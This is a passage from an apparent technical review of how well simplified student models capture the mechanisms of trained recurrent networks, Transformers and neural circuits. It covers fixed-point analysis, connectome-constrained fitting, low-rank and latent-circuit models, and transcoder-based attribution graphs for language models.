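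The survey is evidence that some dynamical features come from the task rather than from the details of the network. It probably overstates the agreement between networks a little, because Maheswaranathan and colleagues could only compare networks with the same number of fixed points and discarded the rest (fewer than 10% in the memory task).

Results on the third task also give a strong reason not to judge students by geometry alone. Trained ReLU networks resembled untrained ReLU networks more than they resembled trained tanh networks. By that measure, a student that can't do the task could look more faithful than one that can.

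### Testing outside the training range

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*. Their simplest example is a network of two tanh neurons that starts in the state (1, 0) and has to be at (0, 1) ten time units later. They trained 10,000 such networks from random starting weights. Some settled at a fixed point near the target, others followed a cycle that passes near it, and others passed through the target and decayed to zero. All of them are in the right place at time 10, but their behavior differs visibly if they keep running.

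They then trained 400 networks on each of three harder tasks. In one task, the network receives two pulses between 20 and 50 steps apart, then has to wait the same interval before producing its own pulse. One network timed the two intervals along separate paths through its state space, and its path for the first interval was part of a cycle. Another used a single path for both. The first pulse started a countdown from the longest interval, and the second pulse moved the state back to an earlier point on the path. If the second pulse is late enough, the countdown runs out and this network responds before the pulse arrives. This flaw didn't show up in training because the second pulse always came within 50 steps.

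Turner and colleagues reduced each network's long-run behaviour to a small graph of states and the transitions between them. Four graphs accounted for 93% of the 400 networks on this task. They also predicted a network's graph from its activity on ordinary trials with better-than-chance accuracy, but confused two of the most common graphs, which differ only in what the network does after responding.

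Architecture influenced which solution a network learned but did not determine it. The most common solution among one type of gated network never appeared among the 400 plain networks, but some other solutions appeared in every architecture. A student whose architecture differs from its teacher's may therefore tend to learn a different solution, even when it is trained on the teacher's outputs.

Turner and colleagues suggest that they found more variety than the 2019 survey because they used different tasks and tested networks on unexpected inputs. The survey's tasks require an informative output at every moment, while theirs require one only at the end of a trial. When they trained networks to add up one of two signals, as in the survey, the networks' responses to unusual inputs differed somewhat, but only in degree. If they are right, a student that has to match its teacher's output at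 every time step should have fewer ways to differ from it internally than one that has to match only the final answer.

A more recent study fits this explanation. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks to switch between four rhythms. Training scored only how much of the power in the average activity fell within the requested frequency band, and did not directly constrain individual neurons. The networks switched rhythm in three ways. A different group of neurons could take over, a shift in the level of activity could change the frequency, or the neurons could change their relative timing so that some rhythms cancelled out in the average. The mechanism used for a given switch varied between training runs, but some features were the same in every run, including a separate group of neurons for the slowest rhythm.

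### Solutions that training seldom finds

When hundreds of trained networks agree, the task may allow only one solution, or the training method may favour one of several. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, separated these explanations by training networks to be different. They first train a reference network in the usual way. They then train a second network on the same task with the loss

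L′ = L + λ·S(R₂, R₁)

L is the ordinary error on the task, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. R₁ and R₂ are the activities of the reference network and the new network, excluding the part that drives the output, since that part has to be similar if both do the task. S is the share of R₁ that a linear function of R₂ can predict. If the penalty were instead on predicting R₂ from R₁, the new network could copy the reference network's solution, add a lot of unrelated activity and still get a low penalty.

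Qian and Pehlevan trained ordinary networks to add up one of two signals, starting from ten random seeds at each of four scales of starting weights. All of them used line attractors, as in the 2019 survey. The penalised networks used oscillations instead of storing the total along a line of slow points. On the three-bit memory task, penalised networks held the bits without relying on stable fixed points, which had seemed to be the universal solution. In some difficult or unfamiliar conditions, the penalised networks performed better than the ordinary ones.

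The agreement in the 2019 survey therefore comes partly from how people train networks. If the teacher and student were both trained in the ordinary way, this shared bias may help, because both will tend towards the same simple solution. It doesn't help in this way when the teacher is a brain. Qian and Pehlevan cite a study by Pagan and colleagues in which a large population of trained RNNs occupied only one corner of the range of solutions compatible with neural recordings.

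The penalty could also be used to test a distilled student. A researcher would train a second student to match the teacher equally well while being as different internally from the first as possible. If that succeeded, the outputs wouldn't be enough to choose between the two mechanisms.

### What a wiring diagram adds

Restricting the student to connections known to exist can narrow the set. In the two-neuron example, suppose the researcher still records only neuron 1 but knows that neuron 2 drives it and that neither neuron excites itself. The variance of neuron 1 is 1 + w²/2, so a variance of 9 means that w is 4 or −4. The false slow decay is no longer possible, but the sign of w stays unknown because reversing the sign of neuron 2's activity does not change neuron 1's statistics.

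Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, tested this approach on a simulated zebrafish larva that turns and swims to follow moving patterns. Of the 36 units in the simulated circuit, eight respond to motion, 24 combine signals from the two eyes, and four control swimming and turning. Because it is a simulation, they knew every connection. They recorded all 36 units while the fish saw four kinds of motion, and held out one kind to test generalisation.

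The first test removed the visual signal from the true circuit's equations and used them to forecast activity. The forecasts were worse than predicting the recent average, because the circuit's activity dies away without input, whereas the real fish was watching a moving pattern the whole time. A researcher who ranked models by forecasting error without giving them the input would have rejected the correct one.

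With the input included, they had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, write candidate models as computer code. A search program kept the ones with low forecasting error and asked for improvements. One search had no restrictions. A second search received structural information about the circuit, which included its order of processing, where recurrent connections exist, and a table of which motion units connect to which two-eye units. It received no information about the sign or strength of any connection. The table compares the best-scoring model from each search:

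| Error | Unrestricted search | Search with wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts, familiar motion | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Forecasts, new motion | 0.13995 | 0.00027 |
| Effective connections | 8.33 | 0.26 |
| Recovery from a push, at rest | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Recovery from a push, swimming | 0.29 | 0.04 |

An effective connection is the change in one unit's next activity caused by a small change in another unit's present activity. Lueckmann and colleagues also perturbed the units by setting them all to their maximum, then watched them return to normal.

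On familiar motion, the unrestricted model was nearly perfect and far better than standard forecasting methods. On new motion, its error was about 500 times that of the model with the wiring. The unrestricted model had mostly failed to learn how the two-eye units depend on the motion units. Instead, it predicted the two-eye units from one another's past activity, which works as long as the same patterns of activity recur. The model with the wiring recovered the pattern of excitation and inhibition between the two groups of units, including the relative strengths.

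The 500-fold gap is partly due to chance, because the unrestricted model with the best score on familiar motion was unusually poor on new motion. Among the 50 best models from each search, the median error on new motion was 0.00833 for the unrestricted models and 0.00030 for the restricted ones, a 28-fold difference. The median errors in effective connections were 7.58 and 0.34, so the difference in mechanism was typical of these models.

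The searches produced separate models, so the study doesn't show the effect of adding the wiring to a finished model. The structural information excluded connections among the two-eye units, which ruled out the unrestricted model's main mistake. The recovered signs and strengths are stronger evidence because the search had to find them from activity. The conditions were about as favourable as possible, with every unit recorded and no unexplained noise.

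Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied a case with unrecorded neurons in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*. A connectome is a map of all the connections in a circuit. Their student has the same connection strengths as its teacher but must learn the properties of the individual neurons, such as how strongly each responds to its input. For 1,000 neurons with two unknown properties each, the student must learn 2,000 numbers instead of a million weights.

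They found that even students given all of the teacher's connection strengths could often perform its task with quite different internal activity. Recording a small subset of the teacher's neurons and training the student to match them removed most of this difference, and the student then predicted the activity of the unrecorded neurons. The number of recordings needed depended on how many dimensions the teacher's activity occupied, not on how many neurons it had. When the student also had to learn the connections, it could match the recorded neurons and still be wrong about the others. This agrees with what Qian and colleagues found when they added hidden units to a student without giving it the teacher's wiring.

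*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that seems to have predicted neural activity without being trained on any recordings. The researchers used the measured connections among 64 types of cell in the fruit fly's visual system and trained the unknown properties so that the network could detect motion. The model's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. It probably helped that all neurons of one type share the same properties in the model, which leaves far fewer unknowns than separate values for each neuron would. The connections are also sparse, and the researchers had a good idea of what the circuit is for. A model of an unfamiliar circuit might have none of these advantages.

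### What perturbations add

Recordings of undisturbed activity mix two things that a perturbation can separate. In a linear network driven by noise, let C(t) hold the covariances between the neurons' activity at one moment and their activity a time t later. Let R(t) hold the responses: how much each neuron has changed a time t after a small push to each of the others. Qian and colleagues use the standard relation

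C(t) = R(t)·S

where S is again the matrix of variances and covariances. If we split the neurons into recorded ones (r) and hidden ones (h), the part of C that a researcher can measure is

C_rr(t) = R_rr(t)·S_rr + R_rh(t)·S_hr

The last term is the contribution of the hidden neurons. A student without hidden neurons can account for that contribution only by changing its own responses, which gives it a false time constant. Perturbing the recorded neurons and observing how they recover measures R_rr directly, without the last term.

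In the two-neuron example with w = 4, a push to neuron 1 fades to 5% of its size after three time units, while the student predicts that 72% will remain. This one experiment on the recorded neuron is enough to reject the student, but the researcher would have to find and push neuron 2 to learn where the missing memory is.

Neuroscientists can now use light to perturb groups of neurons that have been genetically changed to respond to it. Qian and colleagues describe such an experiment by O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues on the motor cortex of monkeys. Models with unrestricted connections, fitted to recordings, didn't readily predict how activity would respond. Models restricted to low rank did capture the activity's fast return to a low-dimensional set of states. The restriction helped in this case, although low-rank teachers are among those that mislead students in the simulations.

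It is still unclear how precisely an experimenter must aim such a push to tell a chain from a line attractor. If the student has abstract variables, the researcher must also translate a push on certain neurons into a push on those variables, and there may be no unique way to do so. Both problems are less serious when the teacher is an artificial network, because the researcher can push any unit as often as necessary and include the teacher's responses in the student's training, much as Wu and colleagues did with swapped activity in BERT.

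## Whether a structured student can hold the teacher's mechanism

Researchers give a student model a simple form hoping it will keep the teacher's mechanism and discard incidental detail. The objection is that a simple form can express only a few mechanisms, so the student will end up with one of them whether or not the teacher uses it. For example, Qian and colleagues' student models of the feedforward chain could compensate for the neurons they lacked only through slow decay.

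Both sides can be right about the same student. In the two-unit system, each unit excites the other with a weight of 0.8 and neither excites itself. Take this student, whose table of weights has rank one:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 0.4x₁ + 0.4x₂

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + 0.4x₁ + 0.4x₂

The sum x₁ + x₂ changes at −0.2 times its value, exactly as in the teacher, so the outputs agree from every starting state. The student also keeps an important property of the teacher, that activity shared by the two units sustains itself. But the student's units also excite themselves, unlike the teacher's, because a rank-one table can't have two units exciting each other unless both also have connections to themselves. When an experimenter holds x₁ at zero, the student's remaining activity fades with a time constant of 1.67 seconds, compared with 1 second in the teacher.

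### Low-rank students of low-rank teachers

In a low-rank RNN with rank R, the table of weights is a product ABᵀ, where A and B each have one row per unit and R columns. If the starting state and any noise lie along the columns of A, the activity is always x = Az, where z is a list of R numbers that follows

τ dz/dt = −z + Bᵀφ(Az) + noise

Here τ is the time constant of a single unit and φ is the activation function. *The geometry of cognition* (2026) points out that the researcher limits the number of variables by choosing the rank, rather than discovering that number from recordings afterwards.

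Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024) tested whether such students can recover teachers of the same form in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*. They trained a rank-two network to oscillate, added strong noise to its state and further noise to the readings of its neurons, and fitted a second low-rank network to those readings. Their fitting method follows many possible paths of the hidden state. At each step it moves every path to a point between the student's prediction and the state inferred from the data, then makes more copies of the paths that explain the data well. The student recovered the oscillation and the amount of noise in the teacher's state, but it got the amount of noise wrong if the method followed too few paths or ignored the data when proposing the next step.

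The student also recovered the oscillation from simulated spikes, apart from a shift and a change of scale. Another rank-two teacher, whose task was to remember one of eight angles after a brief cue, used an approximate ring attractor. A student given the same cues recovered the ring.

A low rank also makes it practical to find every fixed point of a network with ReLU units. In the plane of a rank-two network, each unit switches on or off along a line. Twenty units have about a million possible on-off patterns, but 20 lines divide a plane into at most 211 regions. The rule is linear within each region, so solving at most 211 small equations finds every fixed point. Pals and colleagues found all 17 fixed points of the ring teacher this way. An approximate search with the same amount of computation usually missed some.

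These tests show that the fitting works when the form is right, but not whether the form is right for a brain. When Pals and colleagues fitted one minute of real brain activity, recorded from 64 scalp electrodes, the choice of form changed the explanation. The noisy low-rank student needed three variables to match the accuracy that an earlier method, whose students had no noise in their dynamics, reached with 16. The signal's irregularity comes from complicated chaos in the earlier student and from random pushes on a simple system in the noisy one. Pals and colleagues think the second explanation is probably why three variables were enough, but we can't tell from the accuracy scores which explanation is right. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the earlier study had smoothed the signal first.

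A low-rank student may also leave out connections that matter. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes trained networks in which a low-rank core produced the main pattern of activity, but accurate localisation and robustness to unfamiliar inputs required additional, higher-rank connections. A student with only the core would seem to summarise the teacher well but fail where those connections were needed. *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) reports that even in a low-rank teacher, part of the wiring may influence learning without affecting current activity or outputs. A student could therefore match everything the teacher does now but be wrong about how further training would change it.

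### How the form of the update rule changes what a student learns

A more direct test is to give the same data to students of different forms. Versteeg, Sedler and Pandarinath did this in *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models* (2022), using simulated neurons driven by chaotic systems with known equations. Three of the systems had three variables each. For each system, they converted the state into the spikes of ten neurons and fitted two kinds of student to the spikes.

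One was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common type of RNN. Its new state is a blend of the old state and a candidate:

new state = g · (old state) + (1 − g) · (candidate)

The network computes both g and the candidate from the old state. Each unit is also one of the state variables, so a GRU can follow a more complicated rule only by having more variables. The other student was a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE), in which a separate feedforward network computes the rate of change:

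new state = old state + (time step) · (rate of change)

The separate network had 128 hidden units, however few variables the state had.

On the Arneodo system, a mildly chaotic system adapted from an ecosystem model, a GRU needed ten variables to predict firing rates as well as a neural ODE with three. The models differed more on state R², a measure this study introduced, which is the share of variation in a model's state that a linear function of the true state accounts for. It was 94% for the neural ODE but never exceeded 69% for GRUs, even with 50 variables, so at least 31% of the variation in the GRUs' states had no linear counterpart in the system that produced the data.

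The extra activity also changed the fixed points. Large GRUs reproduced the firing rates accurately, but in every case their fixed points attracted the state from many directions in which the true system's do not. The three-variable neural ODE matched the eigenvalues well at most of the fixed points.

Versteeg, Sedler and Pandarinath then removed parts of the neural ODE to see which ones mattered. Replacing the separate network with an ordinary RNN update severely worsened the fit, as did predicting the next state directly instead of predicting a change to add to the old one. Running in continuous time, the feature that gives neural ODEs their name, made little difference.

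This is good evidence that a student's form can introduce dynamics that its teacher lacks. It also complicates the case for simple forms, because the more faithful student had fewer variables but a rule that nobody could read as an equation. A person can still plot that student's flow in three dimensions and find its fixed points. The true systems were all smooth differential equations with few variables, which suits a neural ODE, so the result may not hold for every teacher.

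Both kinds of student missed a fixed point of the Rössler system that lay far from any trajectory, and both did poorly on the central fixed point of the Lorenz system, which few trajectories approach. In regions without data, a student's dynamics can come only from its form and its training.

### A small circuit inside a large network

A student's mechanism might come from its own form rather than from the teacher. To test this, researchers can use the student to predict features of the teacher that weren't used in the fitting. Langdon and Engel (2025) did this in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, for a decision task in which a cue indicates whether to choose by a display's colour or by its direction of motion. Handmade circuit models usually solve the task by inhibiting the irrelevant feature. Earlier analyses of monkeys and trained RNNs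 had found little such inhibition, which suggested that large networks solve the task in a way that small circuits can't.

The teacher was an RNN with 50 units, and its table of weights had no obvious pattern. The student was a circuit with eight nodes: two for the context, two for the colours, two for the directions of motion and two for the choices. With y for the teacher's activity and x for the activity of the nodes, the model is

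y = Qx

dx/dt = −x + f(wx + vu)

z = cx

where u is the input, z the output, and f the ReLU function. Each column of Q is the pattern of activity across the 50 units that represents one node, and the columns are at right angles to one another. The table w holds the connections between nodes, v the connections from the inputs and c those to the outputs. The method fits all four tables together, by minimising the error in the teacher's activity plus the error in its outputs. Ordinary methods for reducing dimensions can choose x freely to suit the data, whereas here the small circuit has to generate x.

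The fitted circuit accounted for 96% of the variation in the teacher's activity on test data, and its connections were easy to read. Red and rightward motion excited the node for choosing right, while green and leftward motion excited the node for choosing left. Each context node inhibited the nodes for the irrelevant feature, as in the handmade models.

A good fit alone doesn't show that the teacher contains this circuit, so Langdon and Engel worked out what it would imply for the teacher's weights, W. If y = Qx holds at every moment, applying the teacher's rule to the state Qx must give the same result as applying the student's rule to x and then multiplying by Q. When all the units are active, both rules are linear, and equating them gives

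w = QᵀWQ

In the two-unit system, a single node representing equal activity in both units has Q = (0.71, 0.71), and the formula gives w = 0.8. The node excites itself, although neither unit does, because its self-connection represents the loop from each unit through the other and back. A student connection that seems to have no counterpart in the teacher can therefore still represent part of the teacher's mechanism.

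The fitting procedure used the 50-unit network's activity and outputs but not its weights. When Langdon and Engel computed QᵀWQ from those weights, the result correlated at 0.89 with the fitted circuit's connections. The formula holds only approximately in practice, because the fit is imperfect and the inputs and states cover only a few dimensions.

The formula also translates changes in the circuit into changes in the large network. Strengthening the connection from node j to node i by ε corresponds to adding ε·qᵢqⱼᵀ to W, where qᵢ and qⱼ are the columns of Q for the two nodes. This changes many of the large network's weights slightly. In the circuit, weakening the inhibition from the motion-context node to the colour nodes made colour influence choices on trials where only motion should count. Weakening the connection from red to the right choice reduced right choices on colour trials.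 The large network's choices changed in similar ways after the corresponding changes to its weights.

These are strong tests because a circuit that only imitated the teacher's activity would not be expected to pass them. Langdon and Engel also checked how much the fitted circuit depended on the teacher rather than on the task. They trained 200 networks, fitted 100 circuits to each, and kept the ten best for each network. The best circuit's connections had an average correlation of 0.98 with those of the other nine for the same network, while connections varied about four times as much across networks as within them. The circuits fell into three groups, which all inhibited irrelevant features but differed in how evenly they treated the two sides. A circuit from one group fitted networks from the other groups less well, even after Langdon and Engel refitted Q. When they shuffled a teacher's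 activity across types of trial, the fitted circuits could still perform the task, but their connections were less similar to one another.

The student's structure partly determined the result. Langdon and Engel chose the eight nodes and started the fitting with each input connected to its own node. The teacher also suited the method, because eight dimensions accounted for 97.9% of the variation in its activity.

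The conclusions drawn from a structured student can depend on whether its variables can influence one another. Langdon and Engel fitted a circuit model to recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys and found that the neurons suppressed irrelevant features. When they forced all the connections between nodes to be zero and refitted the model to the same recordings, they found much less suppression, as earlier studies had.

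The artificial teacher let them test which kind of description was relevant to behaviour. They trained a linear decoder to read the direction of motion from the 50 units. Irrelevant motion appeared at full strength along the decoder's axis. But pushing the activity along that axis hardly affected the network's choices, while an equal push along the circuit's motion axis shifted them. The information the decoder read from the network therefore had little influence on its decisions.

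They had no such experiment for the monkeys, but they predicted that suppression would be weaker when a monkey made a mistake, and it was, in both animals and both contexts. The eight patterns accounted for only 11% of the variation in one monkey's recorded activity and 7% in the other's, so the circuit is at best a model of the part of the activity related to this task.

### Shrinking the teacher instead of training a new student

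Tamura and Tanaka's October 2026 method builds the student out of the teacher, which limits what the student's form can impose. It makes some of the ten ReLU units in a trained network linear, which merges regions of the network's state space, and then retrains the network. They tested the method on four chaotic systems. Three were versions of the Chua system, whose state moves among three, four or five spirals called scrolls, and the fourth was the Dadras system.

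The table compares small networks trained directly with networks reduced from larger ones. Success means the student visits the right number of fixed points and uses the smallest known number of regions. The last column gives the share of true fixed points that had a fixed point of the reduced students close by.

| System | Fixed points | Success, trained directly | Success, reduced | Fixed points in the right place |
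|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chua, three scrolls | 5 | 23% | 82% | 99% |
| Chua, four scrolls | 7 | 3% | 49% | 96% |
| Chua, five scrolls | 9 | 3% | 8% | 81% |
| Dadras | 5 | 0% | 15% | 22% |

The low rates in the last two rows are partly due to the teachers. Only five of the 30 five-scroll teachers and eight of the 30 Dadras teachers yielded a reduction that qualified for retraining, and Tamura and Tanaka counted the rest as failures. The reduction also lowered accuracy somewhat. In reproducing the long-run distribution of states, the students generally made larger errors than the large teachers but smaller errors than small networks trained directly.

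The Dadras row also shows why counting fixed points isn't enough. A student can have five fixed points, as the true system does, with most of them in the wrong places. Larger networks had only about 60% of the points in the right place before any reduction. The method preserves the teacher's fixed points, including wrong ones.

A control experiment shows that the student inherits useful structure. Tamura and Tanaka took the same teachers and made the same number of ReLU units linear, but chose different units. Success fell from about 80% to 21% for the three-scroll system and from 71% to 14% for the four-scroll system. Both sets of students also started from the teacher's weights, so the difference came from which of the teacher's regions were merged.

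However, retraining can replace some of that structure. In two of the three-scroll examples, merging the teacher's regions left five regions whose transitions included loops. After retraining, the students still had five regions, but the transitions between them formed a simple chain.

The clearest sign of this came from the tasks of storing two or three bits, where the ideal solution has unstable fixed points between the stable ones. The teachers had 37% of the ideal unstable points for two bits and 28% for three, while the successful students had 55% and 41%. The students were closer to the ideal solution than their teachers, even though they generally made more errors on the task. Someone using such a student to explain its teacher would overestimate how closely the teacher matches the ideal solution.

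*A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems* describes a more drastic reduction. Its starting point was DynaMix, a network with about 10,000 parameters that reads a stretch of data from an unfamiliar system, called the context, and continues it. By repeatedly simplifying the network and checking that it still performed well, the researchers arrived at a rule with two parameters. In a version with one parameter, the rule is

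next state = c′ + α(z − c)

where z is the current state, c is the nearest point in the context, and c′ is the point that followed c. Suppose z is 2.1, c is 2 and c′ is 5. If α is 0, the next state is 5, a copy of the context. If α is 1.5, it is 5.15, so the gap between the forecast and the context has grown from 0.1 to 0.15.

Chaos requires the gaps between nearby states to grow. The researchers prove that the forecast always ends in a repeating cycle when α is 0, and that chaos is possible when α is above 1. They found that fitting the rule to predict one step ahead often led to mere copying, whereas fitting it to the long-run distribution of states could recover chaotic behaviour. The same form can therefore hold different mechanisms, depending on its training target.

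The two-parameter rule produced forecasts competitive with those of far larger networks, which is evidence that the task doesn't need the rest of DynaMix. It is weaker evidence that DynaMix itself works by this rule, because the researchers accepted each simplification based on performance, and a network can perform equally well after losing a part it normally uses.

### What a Transformer's dynamics could mean

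All the teachers so far have a state and a rule for updating it. The route Park and colleagues propose starts from a Transformer, which has no fixed-size state. It stores a representation of every earlier input and uses all of them at each step. Because this store grows with every input, no student with a fixed number of variables could be conjugate to it, even if we count the whole store as the state.

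An alternative is to define the state by what it predicts. Two histories put a system in the same predictive state if they lead to the same predictions about every possible future, so predictive states correspond to the states of the minimal machine. For a Transformer that tracks parity, these states are "even" and "odd", however the network computes parity.

Kumar and Isola (2026), in *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence*, built a training method on predictive states. Their aim was to train RNNs better, not to explain Transformers. A Transformer called the encoder reads the inputs up to time t and compresses them into a fixed-size memory mₜ. A second Transformer, the decoder, has to predict the later outputs from mₜ and the later inputs, without seeing the earlier ones. The RNN, f, learns to turn each memory and the next input into the next memory. Training minimises

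L = λ₁ · (error in predicting the future from mₜ) + λ₂ · ‖f(mₜ, xₜ₊₁) − mₜ₊₁‖² + λ₃ · (penalty for memories that are too alike)

The second term involves only one step at a time, so no error signal has to travel back through a long sequence. RNNs trained this way and then fine-tuned did better than conventionally trained RNNs in every setting tested on five synthetic tasks, including copying strings and following operations on a stack.

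The RNN needed fine-tuning because small errors accumulate when it runs on its own memories instead of the encoder's. Kumar and Isola let it run this way and trained it to return to the encoder's trajectory. Its error on a single step only partly predicted how far it would drift over a whole sequence, so one-step error is an unreliable measure of a student's dynamical fidelity.

The method has a problem as a way to recover a teacher's mechanism, because the second term trains the encoder as well as the RNN and so pushes the teacher towards memories that a recurrent student can update. Kumar and Isola measured this effect on a task where the network has to retrieve an item seen much earlier. When the decoder had to predict only one step ahead, the encoder learned what to remember only if the RNN's errors could influence it. Without that influence, the encoder learned what to remember only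 if the decoder had to predict far enough ahead to include the answer. In the first case, the recurrent form helped to create the memory that the student then learned to match.

Training the teacher first and then freezing it avoids this. *Supervising Recurrent Vision Transformers from Bottlenecked Context* (Weinzaepfel, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) does so for a robot that has to work out where a pictured scene lies relative to its current position. The teacher is a Transformer with a bottleneck, a fixed set of vectors that must hold everything it will use from the past. The student is a recurrent network with a memory of the same size, and training brings that memory closer to the teacher's bottleneck at several points in each sequence. The student can't influence the frozen teacher, but the researchers still added the bottleneck to give the student something to match, because an ordinary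 Transformer doesn't have one.

Any such project must assume that some function can compute the next summary, at least approximately, from the present summary and the next observation. Without such a function, the sequence of summaries has no dynamics of its own for a student to recover. Weinzaepfel and colleagues state this assumption and take the success of their students as support for it.

But even a perfect function of this kind wouldn't be the teacher's own rule, because in both studies the teacher computes each summary from the whole history, without using the previous summary. Suppose a Transformer of this type and its recurrent student both track parity, and both have read 110, so the summary is "even". An experimenter overwrites it with "odd" in both models, and the next symbol is 1. The student flips "odd" to "even", which is wrong. The teacher computes its answer from the whole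 sequence, 1101, and correctly gives "odd". The student has the right summaries, but its rule for updating them comes from its own recurrent structure.

The mismatch is greater when the teacher doesn't process the sequence in order. *Invertible Memory Flow Networks* (2026) describes a teacher that merges neighbouring items in pairs, then merges the results in pairs, until one memory remains. This takes three rounds for eight items, while the recurrent student makes eight updates, one per item, and learns to follow a trajectory derived from the teacher's tree of merges.

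Matching can recover the content of the summaries, which may be useful. Kumar and Isola trained small models with two-dimensional memories and plotted them. In retrieval tasks, the many possible histories collapsed into a few clusters, with one for waiting, one for when the important item comes next, and one for each value the item could have. In a task that required copying a string, the memories branched like a tree because every string had to stay distinct. A person can learn from such a plot what the teacher's memory keeps and discards. But the plot would probably look similar for any good model of the same task, so it reveals more about the task than about this particular Transformer.

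On the stack task, the Transformer teacher was more accurate than its student on sequences of the lengths used in training, but the student was much more accurate on longer ones. Kumar and Isola attribute this to the student's recurrent form, which updates a finite state in the same way at every step. The student is therefore a better model of a stack, but using it to predict what the teacher would do with a long sequence would be misleading.

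## Structured substitutes for language models

Researchers build simpler substitutes for large language models because the originals have too many interacting parts to follow directly. Neuroscientists fit small circuits to recordings for a similar reason. Most of the language model substitutes keep the original's sequence of layers, so researchers don't have to match a recurrent update rule to a Transformer, which has none. The substitutes are simpler because few of their units are active at once or few are connected.

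### Simplified versions on unfamiliar inputs

An older way to simplify a trained model is to compress its hidden states. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested what this compression loses. They trained Transformers on tasks including code completion and the Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets such as ([]). These tasks let them separate familiar inputs from systematically new ones. They then simplified the models with dimensionality reduction, which keeps only a few directions of variation in the hidden state, and with clustering, which replaces each state with a typical member of its group.

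The simplified versions matched the originals more closely on familiar kinds of input than on new ones. Sometimes the original handled new inputs that the simplified version got wrong. In other cases the simplified version generalised better, so anyone who studied only that version would have overestimated how general the original's rule was.

One plausible reason is that the compression depends on the data used to choose it. If no string in that data nests brackets more than five deep, the direction that separates depth six from depth seven looks like noise, and the compression discards it. Newer substitutes are much larger and are trained on much broader text, so such gaps should be rarer, though still possible.

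### Sparse features in place of MLP layers

The neurons in a language model's MLP blocks often seem to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda responded with transcoders. A transcoder is trained to imitate a single MLP block, producing the same output from the same input, but it has many more units than the block, and only a few are active at a time. Each of these units, called features, is meant to represent something a person can name.

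Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used transcoders to build substitutes for whole models at the AI company Anthropic. The layers of a Transformer communicate through the residual stream, a running total at each word position that every layer reads from and adds to. In their cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If xₗ is the stream at layer l, the features' activities aₗ and the reconstructed MLP output ŷₗ are

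aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ)

ŷₗ = Σ D(k, l)·aₖ

where the sum runs over layers k from 1 to l. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest alone. The tables Eₗ and D(k, l) hold the weights into and out of the features. With yₗ for the original's MLP output, training minimises

L = Σ ‖ŷₗ − yₗ‖² + λ Σ tanh(c·‖dᵢ‖·aᵢ)

The first sum runs over layers and penalises reconstruction errors. The second runs over features and penalises their activity. Here dᵢ is the list of all of feature i's output weights, and the constants λ and c set the strength and shape of the activity penalty.

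The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active at each token (a word or piece of a word). Its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. A transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

Ameisen and colleagues build what they call a replacement model by substituting the reconstructions for all the MLP outputs while attention runs as usual. The replacement for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They tested only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict. Even so, a replacement model that disagrees with the original on half the prompts in a fair test can't serve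 as a general guide to the original's behaviour.

### A substitute for one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a second, local replacement model for each prompt they study. As Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes the difference, the full version substitutes reconstructions for the MLP outputs, while the local one corrects each reconstruction by its error and so preserves the original outputs. The construction has three steps:

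- Run the original on the prompt and record the difference yₗ − ŷₗ at every layer and position. Add these differences back as fixed error terms.
- Freeze the attention patterns, which set how much each position takes from every earlier one, at their recorded values.
- Freeze the denominators that the model uses to normalise the residual stream.

With the error terms added, the substitute's output exactly equals the original's on that prompt. This match is not evidence of fidelity. The outputs would match even if the transcoder always returned zero, because the error terms would then supply the entire output of every MLP block.

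With everything else frozen, each feature affects later ones in a simple way. The input to a feature is a weighted sum of the earlier features' activities, the words of the prompt and the error terms. If a feature has an activity of 2 and its weight to a later feature is 0.5, it contributes 1 to the later feature's input. Ameisen and colleagues draw these contributions as an attribution graph and prune it to the parts that most influence the output. With their usual settings, pruning removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the explanation.

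The model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the graph for this prompt has three main paths. Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote features for producing that word's first letter in the right position, and these promote "DAG".

Error terms appear in the graph as nodes with no inputs, so their share of the influence measures how much remains unexplained. In one example, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back through features to the words of the prompt, compared with 37% when each layer had a separate transcoder. In a harder case, where a request for malicious software was written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the graph could not show what triggered the model's refusal.

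Because attention is frozen, the graph also doesn't explain why the model attends to a particular word. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally" because it attends to the word that followed "Aunt" earlier. The graph shows only that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph likewise traced the answer "B" to the option labelled B but omitted the step that identified 1945 as correct.

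### Perturbing the original

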